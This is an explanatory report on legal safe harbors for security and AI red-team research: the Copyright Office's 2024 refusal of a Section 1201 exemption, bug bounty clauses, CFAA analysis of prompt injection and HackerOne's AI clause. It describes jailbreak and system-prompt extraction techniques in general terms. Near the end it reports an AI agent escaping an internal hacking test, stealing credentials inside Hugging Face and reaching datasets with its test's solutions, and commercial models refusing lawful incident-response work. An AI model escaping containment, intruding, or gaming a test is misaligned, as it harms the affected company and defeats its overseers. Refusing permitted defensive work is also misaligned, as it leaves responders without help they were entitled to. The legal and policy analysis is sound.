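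ACT, an association of app makers, opposed the petition. So did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and Joint Creators II, a group representing copyright owners. They argued that the exemption was far too broad. Because manufacturers now put AI into televisions and disc players, it might let people break the locks that protect films. They also said the supporters had not shown that researchers needed to circumvent anything, and that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service. A lawyer for Joint Creators II told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

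### The Register's reasons for refusing

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the request to hosted generative AI services. Almost all the evidence concerned such services, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Researchers had less trouble with open-weight models. The academics noted in their evidence that testers concentrated on Meta's models because they could download them and use them without the risk of having an account closed.

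Perlmutter accepted much of the supporters' case. She found that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, and that if it did copy anything protected, all four fair use factors favored it. The petition failed on causation because she concluded that the harms came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that Section 1201 probably did not apply to the research at all.

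#### Control of the platforms

An exemption would not stop an AI company from suspending an account, changing a model in the middle of a study or withholding information about how the model works. Perlmutter cited a paper in which several of the academics had written that "legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". The academics also said in their comments that the risk of losing an account might alone deter researchers.

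She found the same problem in the individual examples. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, limited its tests of the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. It did not report that the researchers would have bypassed Baidu's controls if Section 1201 had allowed it. Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees, but the record contained no sign that it had threatened him under Section 1201.

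The supporters also argued that fear of Section 1201 discouraged research. In a joint letter, the Hacking Policy Council and the academics cited the number of people who had signed an open letter calling for legal protection (Hacking Policy Council, 2024). Perlmutter said that supporters did not necessarily need to show actual legal threats, but she gave weight to the lack of any specific example of a project dropped because of Section 1201.

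This test is hard to meet because people rarely document research they decide not to do. But contract law featured prominently in Park and Thomas's interviews, which gives some support to her view of the cause.

#### Whether the techniques count as circumvention

Perlmutter then compared each obstacle with the wording of Section 1201. A measure "effectively controls access" if a person ordinarily has to supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

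A password check clearly controls access, and a researcher who hacked through one could violate Section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with a valid password. Most federal trial courts that have considered the issue say that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission to use them.

Rate limits do not work like locks, because they require users only to wait, not to supply anything. Researchers who add delays are trying to stay within the limits, and OpenAI's documentation explains how. Perlmutter had less evidence about changing IP addresses. She relied mainly on a case in which a court rejected a Section 1201 claim over a website that blocked certain networks, because people could still reach the site through others.

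Her most important finding for security work concerns safeguards, of which she described three kinds: separate filters, hidden instructions that guide the model, and training that teaches it to refuse. None requires a user to enter anything like a key, and a nearly unlimited variety of prompts will get through. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests is also unreliable. One study found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In another, a set of safeguards blocked 97–99% of harmful requests but also 2–5% of helpful ones.

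The system also processes a jailbreak prompt the same way as any other prompt. Perlmutter thought adding a string of seemingly random text to a request was the technique most like traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this bypassed the safeguard any more than clever wording did. Retraining a model can accidentally weaken its safety training, which suggested that the training was not an effective access control.

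By the same reasoning, an incident responder who rewords a request after a safety classifier blocks it probably does not violate Section 1201, although the provider can still close the responder's account.

### What the other agencies wanted

NTIA supported an exemption that would apply without the AI company's authorization. The supporters' own draft had copied the authorization condition from the security research exemption, so it would not have helped researchers when a company refused permission.

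NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and limits on requests but disagreed about one use of jailbreak prompts. Companies often give a model a hidden set of instructions, called a system prompt, and train the model not to reveal it. NTIA argued that a researcher who tricks the model into revealing it has circumvented an access control. The case for circumvention is stronger here than for most jailbreaks, because the safeguard hides a specific text that may itself be protected by copyright. Perlmutter replied by referring to her general analysis of jailbreak prompts and did not separately address the hidden text.

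NTIA also gave more credence to researchers who said they feared Section 1201. It argued that they could fear the law even if they were already breaking a contract, because the penalties for circumvention could be worse than those for the breach.

As an alternative, NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing exemption as covering at least some AI research, suggesting that biased or infringing output might qualify as a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and partly because its authorization condition would still exclude most of the research. Her refusal leaves the meaning of that phrase unsettled in both the exemption and the Justice Department's charging policy.

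The Justice Department's computer-crime section also wrote to the Office in April 2024, and accounts of its letter differ. Perlmutter said the letter stressed the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety. Karpan (2024), in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, reported "some support" for the proposal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the department called for specific legal protections. None of these accounts mentions a commitment not to prosecute AI researchers. The letter still matters because federal prosecutors must consult the same section before bringing CFAA charges.

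Perlmutter was also concerned that NTIA's version would have let people circumvent controls on other companies' servers, which no earlier exemption had done. She said she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of running models for people the companies had tried to exclude.

The Librarian of Congress adopted all of the Register of Copyrights' recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Suzanne Wilson, the Office's general counsel, later said the refusal of the AI petition was not a judgment on the policy behind the research.

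### Was it a partial win?

The Hacking Policy Council called the refusal a partial win because the reasons for it could help researchers in court. Its founder, Harley Geiger, had argued for the petition at the hearing. He and Tanvi Chopra wrote for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that the Office had "clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate DMCA Section 1201". Researchers could cite the Office's reasoning if a company threatened to sue them over one of these techniques, but they still had no formal exemption, the two wrote.

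Perlmutter's text supports the main point. She counted the lack of a violation as a reason to refuse the exemption, because an unnecessary exemption might imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal. A researcher's lawyer could usefully cite that passage.

But her conclusions are more cautious than "clarified" suggests. She wrote that the research was "unlikely" to fall under Section 1201 and tied her findings to the evidence before her, which she called "thin" in places. She explained that creating new accounts is not circumvention, but added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this conduct". Geiger and Chopra also list prompt injection among the techniques she cleared, though she does not discuss it by name in her analysis. The term usually means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page.

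The Register's reasoning also offers less secure protection than an exemption, which courts would have had to apply. When the Librarian refuses an exemption, a defendant has nothing in the regulation to invoke, and a judge can disagree with the Register's explanation, for example by preferring NTIA's view of hidden system prompts.

Researchers who work outside hosted services gain little from Perlmutter's analysis, which did not cover AI built into cars or phones, where a tester may have to break encryption to reach the model. The security research exemption covers that work if the tester is looking for a security flaw. Geiger and Chopra warned that a tester looking for bias would probably still violate Section 1201.

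The win also applied only to Section 1201. Some AI companies have separately promised not to sue testers under that section, but a researcher can still face a claim under the CFAA or for breach of contract. Geiger and Chopra noted that the Justice Department had said it was exploring CFAA protections for people who report AI flaws, but the department had not changed its charging policy by May 2026.

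### The rulemaking for 2027

The Copyright Office began its tenth rulemaking on June 9, 2026, accepted petitions until August 24, and published a proposed rule on October 28. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition. If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will continue on its present terms from October 2027 to October 2030.

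The Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions and the request on medical device repair into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding names only Class 8, on repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption.

The remaining deadlines for written comments are:

- December 7, 2026, for supporters of the proposed exemptions to submit their full legal arguments and evidence
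- February 22, 2027, for opponents
- March 22, 2027, for replies, which cannot raise new issues or evidence

Online hearings will follow, and then the Register will make her recommendations. If one of the ten classes covers AI research, its supporters will need the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a legal threat that cites Section 1201 or a project someone abandoned because of it. If none does, AI researchers will have to wait for the next cycle to petition for an exemption, unless Congress creates one first.

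## Safe harbors in bug bounty and disclosure programs

A company can protect people who test its systems by giving them permission and promising not to sue, without waiting for Congress or the Librarian of Congress to act. Many companies now do both in a vulnerability disclosure policy, their published rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws. A bug bounty program also pays for the reports. Evans (2018), in *Protecting Security Researchers*, a post for Dropbox, described the disclosure policy as the foundation for bounty programs, because a company can have a good policy without paying anyone.

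A full safe harbor clause deals with three claims that the company could otherwise make against a tester:

- **Hacking.** The company authorizes testing within a stated scope, which takes the tester's access outside the CFAA.
- **Circumvention.** The company promises not to sue under Section 1201 if the tester breaks a digital lock on its software.
- **Breach of contract.** The company waives any terms of service that conflict with the testing, such as a ban on reverse engineering.

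The authorization also helps against prosecutors, who can ignore a promise not to sue.

### Early programs and the DJI dispute

Companies paid for bug reports long before they offered safe harbor. Netscape announced rewards for bugs in a test version of its browser in 1995, according to *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history published by disclose.io. The history traces disclose.io's own clauses to a template policy that the bounty platform Bugcrowd released in July 2014. Companies using the template promised to "not pursue or support any legal action related to your research", but it named no statutes.

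Legal scholar Amit Elazari's *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties* cited a study of 77 policies on the bounty platform HackerOne in January 2016, of which only 17 promised not to take legal action. Some terms left researchers worse off. A program might treat a bug report as acceptance of the company's license agreement, which usually banned the testing that had found the bug. Other programs required researchers to obey all applicable laws but did not authorize them to access anything.

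The Chinese drone maker DJI launched a bug bounty program in August 2017 with rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). DJI did not specify which of its systems researchers could test, according to SecurityWeek. Kevin Finisterre, a drone researcher, found that DJI had accidentally published secret keys in source code on GitHub. Some of the keys gave access to cloud storage that held flight logs and customers' passports and driver's licenses.

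DJI offered Finisterre $30,000, but it presented its terms only after he had done the research, in a nondisclosure agreement he found unacceptable, DroneLife (2017) reported. DJI threatened him with the CFAA while he was working with the company to document the flaw, and its final offer included no protection from legal action, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). He turned down the money and published his findings that November.

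DJI's invitation to test its security named no systems, so Finisterre could have cited it only as weak evidence that he was authorized to open storage full of passports. DJI's later terms, quoted in Elazari's slides, grant participants limited "authorized access" under the CFAA and waive claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

### The 2017 framework and disclose.io's standard clauses

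Companies already had official advice on how to avoid such disputes. In July 2017, a month before DJI launched its program, the Justice Department's computer-crime section published the Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017). It advised organizations to list the systems they wanted tested, name the methods they banned and explain how testers should handle sensitive data. It also suggested three commitments:

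- The organization will not sue or complain to the police over accidental violations made in good faith.
- It considers testing that follows the policy to be "authorized" under the CFAA.
- If someone else takes legal action against a tester who followed the policy, the organization will make that compliance known.

The framework creates no enforceable rights, but it gave companies useful wording.

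Companies were slow to use the framework. Elazari at one point found only four bounty programs whose terms were consistent with it, according to The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own*. In March 2018 Dropbox adopted the framework's language on authorization and added a pledge not to sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Elazari then wrote a template that also authorized testing under state anti-hacking laws such as California's. This matters because the Justice Department's charging policy does not bind state prosecutors.

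Bugcrowd and Elazari launched disclose.io in August 2018 to combine these texts into standard clauses that any organization could copy. The clauses authorize research under both anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws and exempt it from conflicting terms of service. They also describe the research as lawful, helpful and conducted in good faith. Authorizing circumvention may protect a researcher better than promising not to sue, because Section 1201 forbids bypassing access controls only when the copyright owner hasn't authorized it.

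Some large companies still offer only partial protection. diostatus (2026), an audit of 100 American companies, rated Walmart's policy a "Partial Safe Harbor" because Walmart promises not to sue but does not authorize testing. A researcher who relied on that policy would have a defense if Walmart sued, but a weaker one against criminal charges.

### The federal directive of 2020

On September 2, 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered most federal executive branch agencies to publish disclosure policies. The agencies had 180 days to comply, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Each policy could cover a limited set of systems at first but had to cover every internet-accessible system within two years, TechTarget reported.

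The directive, BOD 20-01, requires each agency to authorize research that "the agency concludes" was a good-faith effort to follow its policy, and to promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over it. Under this wording, the agency decides whether a researcher qualifies. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* offers broader protection because it promises authorization to anyone who makes a good-faith effort to comply, whatever the agency later concludes. CISA strongly encourages agencies to keep that language.

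These promises do not bind the Justice Department. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a researcher lacked authorization if the agency running the system had granted it in writing.

### What the Gold Standard Safe Harbor requires

HackerOne launched its Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a short statement that its customers could adopt, on November 16, 2022 (HackerOne, 2022). GitLab, Kayak and Yahoo were among the first to do so. A company that adopts the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith security research as "authorized activity that is protected from adversarial legal action by us". The statement defines such research in almost the same words as the Justice Department's charging policy.

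To be covered by the clause, a researcher must meet that definition, make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines and do the work while the program is active. Under the clause, researchers should also ask the company before doing anything that may be inconsistent with good-faith research or that the guidelines don't address.

The requirement to make a "good faith effort" leaves room for honest mistakes. A researcher who misreads a confusing list of systems can still qualify, but one who knowingly ignores a ban on certain tests probably can't. Adopting the clause does not widen a program's scope. The guidelines differ from program to program and can be strict. Under CISA's template, for example, researchers may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm a flaw, and must stop testing once they have confirmed it or come across sensitive data. They may not take data out,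 keep a way back into the system or use the flaw to reach other systems.

In return, the company agrees not to sue the researcher or report them, even for bypassing the technical protections on in-scope applications. It also waives conflicting terms of service. If someone else takes legal action, the company will take steps to make it known that the work was good-faith research, but it does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

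In January 2026 HackerOne updated its guidance and added a separate clause for research on AI systems. The guidance keeps the same definition of good-faith research, and new programs include the Gold Standard clause by default. Under the guidance, a company should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it may not remove the protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practices, but the guidance does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

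pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the clause in only 171 of the 590 programs (29%) visible to one researcher's account. The underlying data is private. The figure also understates how many programs offer some protection, because companies can write their own clauses, as GitHub does. The audit found that 135 programs had paused submissions. A researcher should ask whether a paused program still counts as "active" before relying on its safe harbor.

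### A flaw that reaches a cloud supplier

Suppose a company runs an online photo album and stores its customers' pictures on servers rented from a cloud supplier. Its disclosure policy covers the album's website and app. A tester finds a flaw that makes the app reveal a secret key. The key appears to open both the company's storage and a server the supplier uses to manage all its clients' accounts.

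| What the tester might access | Can the company authorize it? |
|---|---|
| The album's website and app | Yes, by including them in its scope |
| The company's storage on the supplier's servers | Only if its contract with the supplier or the supplier's own policy allows testing |
| The supplier's management server | No, unless the supplier has agreed |
| Other customers' data on the supplier's servers | No, and the supplier's permission might not be enough either |

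In its 2017 framework, the Department of Justice warned that a company may lack the authority to let testers into a cloud provider's servers unless the provider has agreed. CISA therefore tells agencies to check each supplier's contract or public policy before including a hosted system in scope, and to leave the system out if they can't get permission.

The tester in this example had permission to find the key, because the flaw was in the app. Trying the key on the management server would be a separate act that the company's safe harbor would not cover. If the app had unexpectedly returned data from that server, the tester could argue that the access was unintentional, unless they then went back for more. The safest course is to report the key without using it and let the company contact the supplier.

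Even reporting a flaw carries some risk, because the supplier may want to know who found it. In Elazari's template, the company promises not to share a report with a third party until that party commits not to take legal action. GitHub similarly promises that it will share non-identifying details of a flaw with an affected third party only after notifying the researcher and receiving such a commitment.

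### The Uber case and permission after the fact

DJI tried to settle its terms with Finisterre after he had accessed its data. *United States v. Sullivan* tested whether a company can authorize access retroactively. In that case, though, criminals had broken into Uber, and the defendant was Uber's security chief.

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account and found keys to its Amazon cloud storage. They downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after a similar breach in 2014, but nobody at Uber told it about the new one. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty program. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor told the appeals court that the program's usual maximum had been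 $10,000. The hackers signed a nondisclosure agreement that presented the break-in as research, and they agreed to delete the data.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. The underlying felony was the hackers' violation of the CFAA. Sullivan's lawyers argued in the *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that the CFAA lets computer owners decide "when and on what terms to authorize access". If Uber had validly authorized the access through the bounty agreement, there was no felony to conceal.

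The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025). Judge McKeown pointed out that "without authorization" modifies the present-tense verb "accesses", so a court must judge authorization as of the moment of access. The hackers had no permission when they used the stolen keys, and their crime "could not be laundered through an NDA". The court ruled in March 2025 and amended its opinion in November without changing this conclusion. The Supreme Court declined to review the conviction in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

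A bounty payment cannot retroactively authorize an intrusion. The company can agree afterwards not to sue, but that agreement would not stop a prosecutor. A researcher who goes outside a program's scope could therefore still face criminal charges after being paid for the report.

The ruling also helps honest researchers. The judges noted that if companies could authorize access retroactively, they could also withdraw authorization retroactively and make a previously permitted test a crime. In its guidance, HackerOne tells companies not to remove protection after the fact, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning gives researchers a legal argument against any company that tries.

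In a footnote, the court said it did not need to decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize qualified researchers in advance. The court assumed that it can when it warned about retroactive changes, and the Justice Department takes the same view in its framework. The idea behind every safe harbor clause is therefore well supported, but this court has not formally endorsed it.

### Testing and reports done with AI tools

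The Gold Standard clause places no conditions on tools, so a tester can use an AI model unless the program's guidelines forbid it. The 2017 framework advises organizations to name and ban any testing tools known to harm their systems, and a program could ban AI agents in the same way. A tester who knowingly broke that ban would probably lose the company's promise not to sue. It is less clear that they would also violate the CFAA, because after *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about how to use a system is not necessarily unauthorized access.

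Programs differ in how they treat AI tools. The pwnkit audit scored their policies, calling those that scored 80 or more "AI-tool-ready" and those that scored at least 70 "workable with care". A tester who uses the same AI agent to test several companies therefore needs to check each program's rules.

Testers who use AI can break rules that don't mention it. Under CISA's template, a tester who encounters sensitive data must stop testing and may not disclose the data to anyone else. Pasting it into a hosted model to ask what it is could count as disclosure. The tester must also set up any agent to stop where the tester would have to. In the photo album example, an agent that found the key and immediately tried it on the supplier's server would have gone beyond the company's authorization before the tester could intervene.

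AI tools also make it easy to produce many reports, and programs have begun to restrict who can send them. Node.js, an open-source project, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, after years of growth in low-quality submissions. It began to require a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since February 2026, new researchers without a score have had to contact the project's security team through Slack instead.

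The Node.js rule depends on a researcher's record, so an experienced researcher can still submit a flaw found with AI, while a newcomer has to use the other route even for a flaw found by hand. CISA's template goes further by excluding "a high volume of low-quality reports" from its definition of research. Someone who lets an AI tool send an agency hundreds of unchecked reports could therefore lose the safe harbor, even if the testing did no harm.

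## Safe harbors for people who test AI systems

Bug bounty rules suit people who find ways to break into systems, so they fit AI red teamers badly. Most red teamers already have valid accounts, and the flaw they find may be a harmful answer, which a bounty program may not count as a security flaw. The AI company is also more likely to close their accounts than to sue them, and a promise not to sue does not protect them from losing access.

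### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for these protections.

The legal safe harbor closely follows the standard clauses in bug bounty programs, which authorize testing and waive conflicting terms of service. But it covers research into any model behavior, including answers that the company's usage policy forbids. It also doesn't let the company make the final decision about who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question.

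Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer a research access program with independent review, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those it had wrongly penalized. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to:

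- test only the systems that the company has placed in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

Neither safe harbor requires a company to make its model answer. Red teamers don't need that requirement, because they want to test the safeguards as they are. But the safe harbors would do little for an incident responder, because a safety classifier could still block every malware sample even if the responder kept their account.

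The proposal drew partly on a comparison of policies at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues also knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous.

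The evidence that these policies deter research is weaker because it came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do such research. The authors acknowledged that this left out people who had given up or never had access. The paper therefore shows that companies could shut researchers out and sometimes did, but not how often this happened.

### What companies have changed

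OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic later began paying for new "universal" jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across many requests.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer yet had comprehensive protections. Google's and Meta's legal promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. The paper said policymakers should require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that a safe harbor would produce more evidence on AI risks.

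Klyman and colleagues added that researchers may leave flaws unreported because they don't know when or how to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by members of the group, called for a stronger system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

Companies now invite more of these reports. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A red teamer who finds a harmful answer can submit it there, but a company can reward a report without promising to keep the reporter's account open.

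OpenAI also commissions tests from a network of outside red teamers. It selects members through applications and decides who does each job, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network gives its members permission to test, but that permission doesn't cover applicants OpenAI rejects.

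Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, protects testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers must coordinate with Anthropic on when to publish, and may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that the flaw exists. That limit makes sense for a break-in, where opening one file can be enough proof, but it fits red teaming badly because measuring how often a safeguard fails can take thousands of attempts.

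### Can a prompt violate the CFAA?

A promise not to sue matters more if the company might otherwise have a case. In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright lawsuit, not suing under the CFAA, but its claim showed researchers that an AI company was willing to describe prompting as hacking.

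Later that year, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar analyzed whether prompt injection can break the law. They used the term broadly, for any input that makes a model behave contrary to its designers' objectives, including jailbreaks.

Their clearest case for liability is a person who has no permission to use the system, gets past a login page, and then extracts information from the model.

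Most red teamers have accounts, so a court would have to decide whether they exceeded their authorized access. Under *Van Buren*, that depends on whether they obtained information from an area of the computer that was off limits to them. The Supreme Court's examples were files, folders and databases. A chatbot has an input box, hidden instructions, filters and a model, and the decision gives little guidance on whether these are separate areas.

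Albert and colleagues found support for two readings in the opinion. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden area. Under that reading, a user who types into the text box has not entered a new area, even if the model reveals its hidden instructions. They compared this user to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling a secret. Other passages describe exceeding access as obtaining off-limits information by any route. Under that reading, getting restricted text past a filter might be enough.

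In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argued for liability. In his view, the code that restricts a model's answers is a gate, and a user who deliberately bypasses it has accessed the computer without authorization. He compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that manipulates a database to reveal or change restricted records. He also argued that text generated on the spot is information obtained from a computer, just as a stored file is.

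Bush and Gray pointed out in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that a language model processes its operator's instructions and outside content as one stream, with no enforced boundary between them. This weakens the database comparison because it makes it hard to say where one area stops and another begins. Kilovaty himself conceded that it is hard to tell whether a model's restrictions are real barriers or, in Kerr's phrase, "speed bumps".

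The case for liability also depends on what the tester obtains. A red teamer who extracts hidden instructions or private training data takes a greater legal risk than one who provokes a harmful answer, because that material already existed and the company meant to keep users away from it. If a model writes forbidden malware on request, the text did not exist beforehand, so the tester did not access stored material that was off limits.

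Albert and colleagues found that a valid account does not protect testers from the CFAA's ban on sending damaging code, but that courts have generally held that disclosing information is not damage. Taking a service offline, even briefly, probably counts as damage, as does corrupting a model so that it misleads other users. Testers can avoid most of this risk by keeping the effects of a test within their own sessions.

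Some attacks plant instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI model later reads. The victim's model then retrieves the information the attacker wants, so it is unclear who accessed the computer and whether they did so intentionally. Albert and colleagues thought this uncertainty made liability less likely, and Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes such attacks as poorly covered by cybercrime law. The uncertainty could help thieves as well as honest testers.

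A defendant might also invoke the First Amendment, since many prompts are plain English. A court could read the CFAA narrowly to avoid punishing speech, or it could decide that a prompt is more like software because the user sends it to make a machine do something.

Albert and colleagues concluded that the case for liability is often reasonable but not definitive. They recommended voluntary safe harbors and, for more lasting protection, changes to the statute. The Justice Department could reduce the criminal risk sooner by explaining how its charging policy applies to AI. HackerOne had pressed the department to do so. In January 2026 the company's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

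### HackerOne's AI research safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance, it covers tests of how an AI system behaves, including tests for unintended outputs, ways around safety measures and robustness problems. The work can qualify even if it isn't traditional security research, so a tester doesn't have to argue that a biased answer is a security flaw.

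A company that adopts the clause promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne does not list continued account access among these promises. A suspended tester could cite the terms-of-service exemption, but that is weaker than a promise of reinstatement.

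Like the Gold Standard clause, it excludes research done in bad faith and leaves a program's scope unchanged. It also applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For example, an airline that runs a customer service chatbot on an AI company's model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it can't waive the AI company's claims or stop that company from cutting off access to the model.

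Unlike the Gold Standard clause, the AI clause is not on by default. HackerOne recommends turning it on, and a company that does so can turn it off only through HackerOne's staff. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the clause. Adopters display a badge on their program pages, which testers should look for before starting.

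### The EU code and outside evaluators

The European Union has approached the problem by setting duties for AI companies. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

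The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. Appendix 3.5 requires these companies to have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists two exemptions: a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

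A duty to use evaluators does not by itself protect them, but the chapter's Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, forbids legal and technical retaliation against independent external evaluators over their tests or published findings. The protection applies only if evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the model and following the company's disclosure procedure. The measure nearly combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But companies choose these evaluators from among applicants, so it does not clearly protect a red teamer who tests through an ordinary account.

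### Attackers who pose as researchers

An AI company can object to safe harbors because someone who wants malware can claim to be a red teamer. Longpre and colleagues replied that their legal safe harbor depends on what people do, not who they are, so an impostor who sold the malware would break its conditions and get no protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends specific conditions, which a court or other reviewer could apply after the fact, and rejects blanket immunity.

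This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company loses little by waiting to see what someone did before deciding whether to sue.

The argument for a safe harbor is much less convincing for account suspensions. Companies suspend accounts to stop misuse in progress, and by the time anyone reviews the case, an attacker posing as a researcher may already have the malware. Longpre and colleagues accepted that companies would need a way to tell researchers from attackers, and suggested two.

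Under one proposal, universities, nonprofits or government bodies would review their own researchers in advance. Each organization would give the researchers it approves access to AI models through its own keys, the codes that identify who is sending requests. A company could then trace misuse to the organization, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

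The other proposal is to let researchers appeal a suspension through a transparent process, ideally with an independent reviewer. The company would publish its criteria and explain its decisions, so that other researchers could object if it shut out legitimate work.

Appeals and approval by an outside organization both have drawbacks for honest researchers. An organization held responsible for misuse has good reason to approve only people it knows, which could exclude the independent testers the proposal was meant to help. Companies might also accept only a few partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged. A researcher who appeals stays locked out until someone decides the case, and the reviewer may have only a log of prompts that an attacker could also have written.

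By 2025, Klyman and colleagues described the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers". An unvetted tester could therefore have a strong defense against a lawsuit and still lose their account.

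## Hugging Face's blocked incident response in July 2026

Refusals by AI models can stop lawful security work, as can losing an account. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, commercial AI models refused much of the work.

### The intrusion

The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an internal hacking test at OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not know this origin when it began to investigate. The agent's recovered actions run from July 9 to July 13, according to a summary of Hugging Face's forensic account reposted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agent first set up a base on a stranger's server, then spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

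Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The agent uploaded datasets whose settings made a server reveal its files, including secret keys, and later made it run the agent's code. According to Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure, the agent then stole more credentials and spread into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack but failed to raise the alert's priority and page the on-call team, which delayed the response. Some of the delay was therefore unrelated to refusals by commercial models.

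The security team cut off the agent's network access on July 13. The company closed the routes the agent had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. The only customer content the agent had reached was five datasets that appeared to hold solutions to the test it was taking.

### From the commercial models to GLM-5.2

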